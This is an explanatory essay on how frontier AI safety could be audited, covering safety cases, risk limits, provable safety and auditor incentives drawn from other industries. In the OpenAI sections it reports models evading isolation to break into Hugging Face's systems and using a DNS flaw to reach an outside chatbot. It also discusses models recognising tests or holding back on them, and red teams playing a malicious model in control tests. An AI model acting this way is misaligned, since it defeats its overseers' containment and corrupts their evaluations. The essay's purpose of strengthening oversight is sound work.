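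*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the same reasoning to aircraft and other safety-critical systems. It mentions the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough safety assessments turned out to be badly wrong. In a talk on the paper, Bishop and colleagues gave an example in which assessors are 90 per cent sure that a risk is one in a million, but can't rule out that disaster is certain if they are wrong. The worst-case risk is then about one in ten. Judges mean roughly 90 per cent certainty by proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

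These are upper bounds, and they depend on the figure chosen for the case where the argument fails. Bishop and colleagues note that safety claims that prove wrong usually do not seem very dangerously wrong, and scheduled air travel is very safe even though nobody could have proved this in advance. They advise introducing new systems cautiously and monitoring them, so that experience gradually replaces the initial claim. The bounds improve slowly. If assessors begin 80 per cent sure that the risk is at most one in 100,000 per use, they need about 1,000 uses without an accident before they can put the worst-case risk at one in 10,000.

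Cautious release suits harms that are serious but limited, since an early accident with one aircraft can lead to repairs on the rest. It works less well if the first failure could be a pandemic, because people can learn from experience only by risking that failure.

It is also hard to say where a figure such as "1 per cent chance of a flaw" should come from. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, but with AI language models in place of the experts. An advantage is that others can repeat the procedure, but the models may share blind spots, which is the Knight and Leveson problem again. The paper also calls for people inside and outside the company to search for flaws in the argument. This seems more promising, because the developer can repair a specific flaw. Strigini (2025) makes the related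 argument that writing out the probabilities can show that a claim is outlandish, while a more modest version may be provable.

### Mathematical proof instead of testing

A proof could in principle avoid the limits of testing, because it covers every case. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only route to guaranteed control of AI systems with human-level abilities or beyond. Tegmark, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.

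Under Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, people write a precise specification of what a system must never do, with help from AI. AI tools then write a program and a proof that it meets the specification. Computer hardware checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. The scheme relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A proof checker can be short (Tegmark and Omohundro mention one only 300 lines long), so nobody would need to trust the AI that found the proof. It also would not matter whether an AI could tell it was being tested, because the guarantee does not rest on observed behavior.

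The programs that end up running would generally be ordinary code, which AI would write by extracting what a neural network has learned. Neural networks, the kind of system behind today's language models, have workings too messy to prove much about. The developer of a current frontier model would therefore have to build a different kind of system before an auditor could ask for the proof.

AI has become much better at producing machine-checked proofs since 2023, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted. That makes writing the specification the harder part. Their example, a rule that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, is fairly easy to state formally. "Never help anyone make a biological weapon" is far harder, because it requires a formal account of which molecules harm people and what a user could do with an answer. If the specification leaves out a route to harm, the system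 will still be dangerous despite a valid proof.

A proof also applies to a mathematical description of the world, and the description may be wrong. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* illustrates this with an attack called rowhammer. According to a computer's circuit diagram, a program can't change a memory cell that it never writes to. In real chips, rapidly changing the cells on either side can disturb the one in the middle. The page is from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, yet it rejects literal proof as a standard, calling it unattainable and probably not worth the cost. It argues for stopping because disaster is the likely outcome, so its case doesn't depend on tiny remaining risks.

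Proofs are still useful despite both objections. A proof that outsiders can't break into the computers holding a model would remove one danger, and an auditor could check it in moments. The auditor would spend their time on the specification and the assumptions about the hardware, where the argument could still be flawed.

### Numerical limits, with the burden on developers

*Affirmative safety* (2024) keeps the letter's burden of proof but replaces "beyond a reasonable doubt" with numerical risk limits. A regulator would list the main kinds of catastrophe and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. A developer would have to present evidence that its activities keep each risk below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits include one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI, and one in 1,000 for a severe economic shock.

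The precedent for this standard is nuclear power, where American regulators expect reactor designers to show that core damage will occur less than once in 10,000 years. Designers can base these estimates partly on the failure records of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable records for the ways a frontier model might contribute to a catastrophe.

The paper therefore proposes several kinds of evidence besides ordinary testing, including evidence about a model's internals. A regulator could prepare 100 models that give identical answers, some of them trained to disobey when they think nobody is watching, and ask the developer to identify those by examining their internal workings. A developer that failed would have little basis for claiming to know that its own model was honest. The paper also counts evidence about the training process, information security and emergency planning.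 It acknowledges that no known method guarantees that a powerful model will report its beliefs accurately.

The limits look very strict next to the earlier examples. In the flawed argument example, the overall risk was one in 10,000, ten times too high for a limit of one in 100,000. Better test scores would not lower the risk enough, so the developer would have to make a flaw in the argument ten times less likely, or make a flaw ten times less likely to lead to catastrophe. Restricting who can use the model, or making it easy to shut down, might make catastrophe less likely if there is a flaw.

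A risk limit must also specify what it applies to. If a limit of one in 100,000 applied to each new model, and all developers together released 50 models a year, the total risk over ten years could reach about 0.5 per cent. If the same limit applied to the whole industry for a year, the ten-year total could reach only about 0.01 per cent, but someone would have to divide the allowed risk among competing companies.

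Numerical limits improve on the letter's wording mainly because other people can dispute them. A critic can argue that one in 100,000 is too lax for a pandemic, or that a developer's evidence supports only one in 500. If no developer can meet the limits, the regulator must either refuse every application, which amounts to an indefinite pause, or raise the limits publicly.

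## Safety cases as the argument an auditor would judge

Because testing alone can't establish very low failure rates, high-hazard industries supplement it with safety cases. A company that wants to run an oil platform, for example, writes out its argument that the platform is safe enough and attaches the evidence, including test results, design calculations, maintenance records and emergency plans. A reviewer can then see how much of the conclusion rests on tests and how much on other evidence.

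Safety cases also make companies look for dangers that no general rulebook mentions. In 1988 an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator identify the major hazards of its own installation and show that they were under control. The approach appeals to people who work on frontier AI, where auditors have no accepted criteria to check a model against.

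### How the argument is built

A safety case starts with a top claim about a particular system and setting. The author divides it into sub-claims that together would make it true, and keeps dividing until each sub-claim rests on evidence that someone can check. The author also states the argument's assumptions and the rebuttals, which are reasons a step might fail. Each rebuttal needs an answer or an admission that there isn't one.

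Suppose a developer wants to release a small, cheap model and argues that it lacks the ability to break into computer networks.

| Part of the case | What the developer writes | A possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model in our app will not noticeably increase serious attacks on computer networks | "Noticeably" needs a number |
| Sub-claim 1 | The model could increase attacks only by carrying them out or by coaching a beginner | It might also save experts time |
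| Sub-claim 2 | A model that could do either would solve at least one of our 40 test break-ins | The tests may demand skills that real attacks don't |
| Sub-claim 3 | The model can't solve any of them | The testers may have used it badly, or it may have held back |
| Evidence | No successes in 200 attempts, five at each test | Real attackers may try far more often |
| Assumption | People can reach the model only through the app, which gives it no extra tools | The company may add tools later, or someone may steal the model |

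An auditor should test sub-claim 3 first. The developer claims that the model can't solve the tests but has shown only that it didn't. A clumsy prompt or missing software could explain the failures just as well. Testing this sub-claim also takes little work compared with checking whether sub-claim 1 lists every route to harm. The auditor gives a few specialists a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and lets them equip it with good tools and train it on similar problems. If the model then breaks in even once, the sub-claim is false.

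The numbers are also weaker evidence than they look. By the rule of three, 200 failures are compatible with a success rate of 1.5 per cent per attempt. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

### The main kinds of AI safety argument

Early work on AI safety cases sorted them by the reason they give for expecting no catastrophe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguished four:

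- Inability: the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, as in the example above.
- Control: the system might be capable of causing one, but isolation, monitoring and limited permissions would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the system would behave well even if nothing stopped it from doing harm.
- Deference: other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge that it is safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely more on arguments from trustworthiness and deference as AI systems became more powerful. Inability arguments, at least, are already getting harder to make. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), required a written case about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals if the model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But the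 company found it increasingly difficult to rule out that the model had, and found the assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

UK AISI and its collaborators have since worked out several of these arguments in more detail. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks, which the example above loosely follows. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that might leak a company's data. A team of people plays a malicious model and tries to get data past the safeguards. The developer then has to argue that the team tried at least as hard and as cleverly as the real model could, and that the safeguards will work as well in use as they did in the test.

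Trustworthiness is the least developed of the three. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) supposes that a developer trains a model by having copies of it debate each other in front of a judge. One of its sub-claims is that a model that does well in these debates is mostly honest. Nobody has established this, and the sketch presents it as a research problem. An auditor would have to reject such a case today, but could identify this sub-claim as the reason.

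### The safety case for the Nimrod

Even a full set of claims and evidence is no protection if nobody examines it. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

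The review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a danger that built up over two decades. Fuel probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling, and a hot duct set it alight. The manufacturers had fitted the duct around 1969, extended the system around 1979, and added permanent refuelling equipment around 1989.

Three organisations could have caught the problem. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

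BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the impression at meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much was left. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off on the work without reading any of the reports.

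Haddon-Cave explained that the people involved already assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a matter of filling in forms. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety" and listed "audits of process only" among its causes. An auditor who checked only process would confirm that a hazard log existed but would not assess whether the aircraft might catch fire.

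The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The aircraft had carried its permanent refuelling equipment for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began, so much of the record came from a different design. In November 2004, before the case was finished, a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE's response that the cause "will never finally be determined". That may be true, since most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could recover it. But it doesn't answer the criticism of the safety case, because leaving a fire hazard unresolved and signing off without reading the safety case would be serious failures even if the aircraft had landed safely.

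### Adversarial review and recorded doubts

Some critics think the method itself is at fault. Leveson (2011), a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She preferred to have engineers look for ways the system is unsafe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He proposed calling them "Risk Cases", and *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, lists the qualities he wanted, including that they be succinct and "home-grown". Home-grown means that the organisation responsible for the aircraft should write the case itself instead of paying a contractor. This is compatible with independent review, since outsiders can look for flaws in an argument written by the people who know the system best.

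Other defenders of safety cases want the procedure to include a search for flaws. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also consider a risk case, which argues that the system is too dangerous, so that they weigh both sides, as in a trial. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes that authors record every credible doubt about their own argument and show how they resolved it. A reviewer could then see which doubts the authors had considered and look for others.

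Recording doubts and adversarial review both answer Leveson's objection better than a promise to be objective would. But the Nimrod case shows that recording doubts isn't enough. BAE had listed the fatal hazard as unresolved, and the aircraft kept flying. There must also be a rule that nobody may approve the system until someone with the necessary knowledge has resolved the serious doubts. Adversarial review can also fail, because a reviewer who wants to please the client can write a weak risk case.

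### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI began to adopt the method after a serious failure in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives scores. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

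卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure, which includes a form of adversarial review. The training team argues that its alignment training (training the model to behave as intended), isolation and monitoring are adequate. Another employee then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company is to carry out a plan to pause all the affected runs.

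These rules would have helped with the Nimrod, where nobody had to write down the opposing argument. But they depend on employees being willing to criticise a colleague's work in front of senior management. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies that former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme, and Korbak had led the work on the control sketch described above. The letter gives only their side of a disputed dismissal. But if they are right that employees are afraid, future dissent reports may be milder than what the employees writing them really think.

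In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a system of staged reviews and layered safeguards that runs from training to public release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before its public release. The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

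The main argument changes between stages. During research, OpenAI uses a control argument that relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, which is closer to a trustworthiness argument. An auditor would therefore find the reasoning hardest to check at the stages where the model has the most freedom.

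One incident shows why the parts of a control argument need separate checks. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. A safety case that described the model only as "contained and monitored" would have obscured the fact that the isolation failed, the monitoring worked and the response was slow.

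Most of the review is internal. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The September guidelines also call for auditors to have enough access to verify a safety case, and in November *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that outside assessors would work inside OpenAI. The public gets test results for new models and the findings of investigations into serious incidents, but OpenAI has not made a similar promise to publish its safety cases. Outsiders may therefore learn how a safety case failed without having seen it beforehand.

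### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning. Since version 3 of its framework took effect in February 2026, it has issued risk reports that cover all its deployed models. The first is more than 100 pages long and evaluates how far the company's AI systems pose catastrophic risks, given their capabilities and safeguards. It is meant to estimate a danger rather than defend a verdict of "safe", so it is closer in purpose to Haddon-Cave's risk cases than to the Nimrod safety case.

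The public version of the first report has blacked-out passages, and Anthropic withheld one appendix entirely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw five passages missing from the public version when it reviewed the section on automated AI research, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how Anthropic protects its models would help thieves. But readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or spares the company embarrassment, so at least one outsider needs to see the full text and say whether the redactions are fair.

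The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has separate sections on redactions and on the selection and access of external reviewers. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has had to approve them. The trust may also request an external review. The August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noted that the trust had not requested a review of it and argued that it should do so for the next one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, calls the risk reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

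For the August report, Anthropic also tried a new kind of reviewer, its own model Claude Mythos 5. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether a section of the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model finished in 24 minutes and called the section candid and largely faithful. Anthropic also published the model's three criticisms, including that one part was "more reassuring than the full record".

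A reviewer that can search a company's records in minutes could catch omissions that a human auditor would miss, and its criticisms are useful because anyone with access can check them. Its favourable verdict deserves much less weight, because the review depends on Claude models and the report is partly about whether those models can be trusted.

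## What other industries show about auditors paid by those they audit

Anthropic chooses the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Companies in most industries likewise choose their own auditors, and they also pay them. This arrangement costs governments little and lets a company find an auditor who understands its business, but it gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could turn into "rubber stamping" if auditors compete for developers' contracts. They don't recommend a particular alternative, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India.

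### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, but the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

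Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Before the experiment, the regulators, auditors and plants all told them that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

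The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
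- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges re-checked some plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants were above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent were. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the re-checks found only 19 per cent. They seem to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

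The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came mainly from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

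Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped.

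Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

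The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost an extra $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

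The regulator approved a permanent reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is fixed and software now assigns the auditors at random.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment and leave fees to later guidelines. However, the rules list an auditor's tasks as including audits assigned by the company itself, without explaining how this fits with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for unclear authority and poor transparency.

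### Further evidence from Italy and carbon markets

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who picks the auditor. Mayors used to choose the auditors of their towns' budgets. In 2011 the national government replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that had not yet done so.

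Before the reform, 57 per cent of auditors were reappointed for a second term and 31 per cent lived in the town they audited. Both figures fell to about 1 per cent. Towns' budget surpluses rose by 8 per cent and their debt repayments by 9 per cent, mostly because the towns collected more property tax. The gains were larger where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed.

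But the gains were also larger where the auditor had more expertise, so Vannutelli suggests that random assignment may involve a trade-off between an auditor's impartiality and knowledge of the job. The reform was also politically fragile, and in 2019 the larger municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

Evidence from carbon offsets is weaker. Companies buy offset credits to compensate for their emissions, and auditors check whether the projects that generate the credits deliver the claimed reductions. Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles conclude that auditors can't vouch for the credits when the companies they inspect choose and pay them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). They attribute part of the problem to unconscious bias, which even an honest auditor may have. The climate news outlet Drilled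 reports that they also point out that sellers, buyers and registries all gain when projects claim more credits.

*Beyond the Headlines*, a reply from Verra, a large registry, objects that the researchers picked 95 of 2,485 projects that they already knew had overstated their credits. Verra has a stake, but the objection is fair, because a sample of known failures shows that audits can miss serious problems but not how often they do.

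### What carries over to AI companies

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to incentives, and there is no obvious reason AI auditors would be different. But frontier AI lacks several features that made the reform work in Gujarat.

A second team can easily check a pollution audit by sampling the same chimney with the same instruments and comparing the results. There is no similar measurement of whether an AI model is safe, though a second team could still repeat parts of an AI audit, including some of the tests. But if auditors earned bonuses for matching these re-checks, they might concentrate on whatever is easy to repeat and neglect the harder judgments.

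Random re-checks also deter cheating better when each auditor does many audits. If an auditor falsifies ten reports and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of a re-check, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will be re-checked. An AI auditor that falsifies the only report it writes that year faces a 20 per cent chance. With so few audits, a regulator would have to re-check nearly all of them to deter cheating equally well.

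Random assignment also protects auditors' independence less in a small market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and hundreds of plants, so an auditor who angered one plant lost little. AI auditors deal with the same few developers repeatedly, and some of their staff may hope to work for one. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators depend on developers for access to future models, which gives them a reason to soften criticism even if somebody else pays them. A central pool of money to pay auditors would therefore have to come with a right of access to the models.

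Auditors also need time to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. For complex businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. They note that an audit market with only a few firms can encourage good work, because each firm has a valuable reputation to protect. But they cite recent American history as a reason to doubt that reputation is enough without a regulator.

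### Enron and the oversight of auditors

Enron, an American energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over four years. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting.

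Consulting income plausibly made Andersen reluctant to challenge Enron, as is usually argued, but the audit fee alone was large enough to be worth protecting. The two together were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived losing Enron as a client. The Houston partners who ran the account had much more to lose. A rule that limits how much of a firm's income comes from one client would not address this problem, because the pressure falls on individual partners.

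Andersen's reputation didn't prevent the failure, although losing it helped to destroy the firm. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the PCAOB, a nonprofit body that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects those firms' work and can fine them. Some proposals for AI include a similar "auditor of auditors". The audited company still pays its auditor, however. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had wanted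 companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it.

Research suggests that the inspections helped. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors subject to inspection with those that were not. Auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is less conclusive than a randomised experiment.

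Oversight also reduced the number of firms auditing listed companies. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small firms left this market after the act. These firms tended to do poorer work than those that stayed, so clients probably benefited. But frontier AI has only a handful of specialised evaluators, and losing even a few could leave some developers without an auditor.

### Breast implants and announced inspections

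Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Around 300,000 women received them. European law required PIP to have its quality system certified, and for this it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV Rheinland inspected the factory repeatedly over more than a decade without discovering the fraud.

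PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, and its employees hid the industrial silicone beforehand. The inspectors mainly reviewed procedures and documents and did not test the implants. French health officials found the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that its inspectors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left compensation to national law.

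Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim, but the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

Under the European ruling, certifiers had to investigate only when there was evidence of a problem, but routine checks of documents that the company had prepared were unlikely to produce any. The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices closed much of this gap by requiring certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

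Records that a company keeps for other purposes are especially useful to auditors because they are harder to falsify consistently. PIP's invoices could have shown that it had not bought enough medical silicone for the implants it sold. AI auditors could use computing bills in the same way.

### Volkswagen's test-recognition software

Volkswagen fraudulently passed tests of the product itself. Regulators measured emissions in laboratories while running each car through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise the test from signals such as speed, steering and air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

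Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned the work. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road testing alone did not explain the high readings.

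The researchers published these road test results in May 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, only after regulators threatened to withhold the approval it needed to sell the next year's diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

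Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem for AI auditors, except that a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. More laboratory tests would not have caught Volkswagen. For AI, the closest equivalent to a road test is to examine how the model behaves in real use. This is harder for outsiders because only the developer and its business customers hold the records of what a closed model does for its users, whereas anyone could buy a Volkswagen and attach instruments to it.

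### Design rules and their costs

These cases support six rules for AI audits, each of which has a price.

| Rule | Main support | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer assigns the auditor and sets the fee | Gujarat and Italy | The auditor may know the developer's systems less well |
| A second team repeats part of the audit | Gujarat | More people see secret material, and some judgments can't be repeated |
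| A public body inspects auditors and can ban them | Enron | Some auditors leave a market that already has too few |
| Auditors can arrive unannounced, test the product and read business records | PIP | Visits disrupt work and could expose trade secrets |
| Auditors check behavior in real use as well as in tests | Volkswagen | Users lose some privacy, and harm may come before detection |
| Someone with power over the developer receives the findings and acts on them | Gujarat and Volkswagen | Developers have more reason to hide problems and dispute findings |

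A longer assignment gives an auditor time to understand a developer, but also time to become friendly with its staff. One compromise is a single, non-renewable term of several years, which removes the hope of reappointment that seems to have influenced Italian auditors. The auditor would still need protection from dismissal during the term.

Governments could avoid the payment problem by doing the audits themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit systems and found that public bodies tended to do more of the work where risks were high and a few companies dominated the market. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical AI tests and leave much of the rest to private auditors under public oversight. The comparison describes how industries divide the work but does not measure which division works best. Their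 proposal also implies a public staff of possibly hundreds in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union.

Public oversight can also become nominal. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator delegated so much checking that Boeing certified 96 per cent of the parts of the 737 MAX itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator and had its authority, but Boeing still paid them, and in internal surveys 39 per cent reported "undue pressure" from management.

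Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers as possible payers, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This is promising for losses the insurer would have to cover, but less so for a catastrophe, because policies cap what the insurer pays and it has little financial reason to investigate harm far beyond the cap. A regulator could avoid that problem by collecting a compulsory levy from developers and spending it on auditors. But the levy would require a law, and the amount developers pay would then depend on how well the regulator resists their lobbying.

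## What the OECD does now and whether it could audit

A national regulator can inspect only the developers within its reach, but people worldwide use the same few frontier models. An international auditor could inspect developers that a national regulator cannot. The OECD, whose AI Principles the 2023 letter cited in a footnote, is an obvious candidate. It already publishes reports from several frontier developers about how they manage risk, and it has overseen the inspection of chemical laboratories for decades, but its schemes leave the inspection of companies to national authorities.

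### Members and legal powers

The OECD has 38 member countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and most of the European Union. China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not members.

The OECD's governing Council has two main kinds of instrument. A Decision legally binds every member except those that abstain. A Recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adopt one make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. *Mutual acceptance of data*, an article on the OECD's chemical-testing rules, notes that the organisation decides by consensus, not by majority. A government that opposes a proposed Decision can therefore block it, or abstain and not be bound by it. Decisions apply to governments, so they affect a developer only through national law.

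The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains its AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. By May 2024 it had 47 adherents, including the EU (OECD, 2024). China is loosely connected to it as a member of the G20, whose leaders welcomed principles drawn from it in June 2019.

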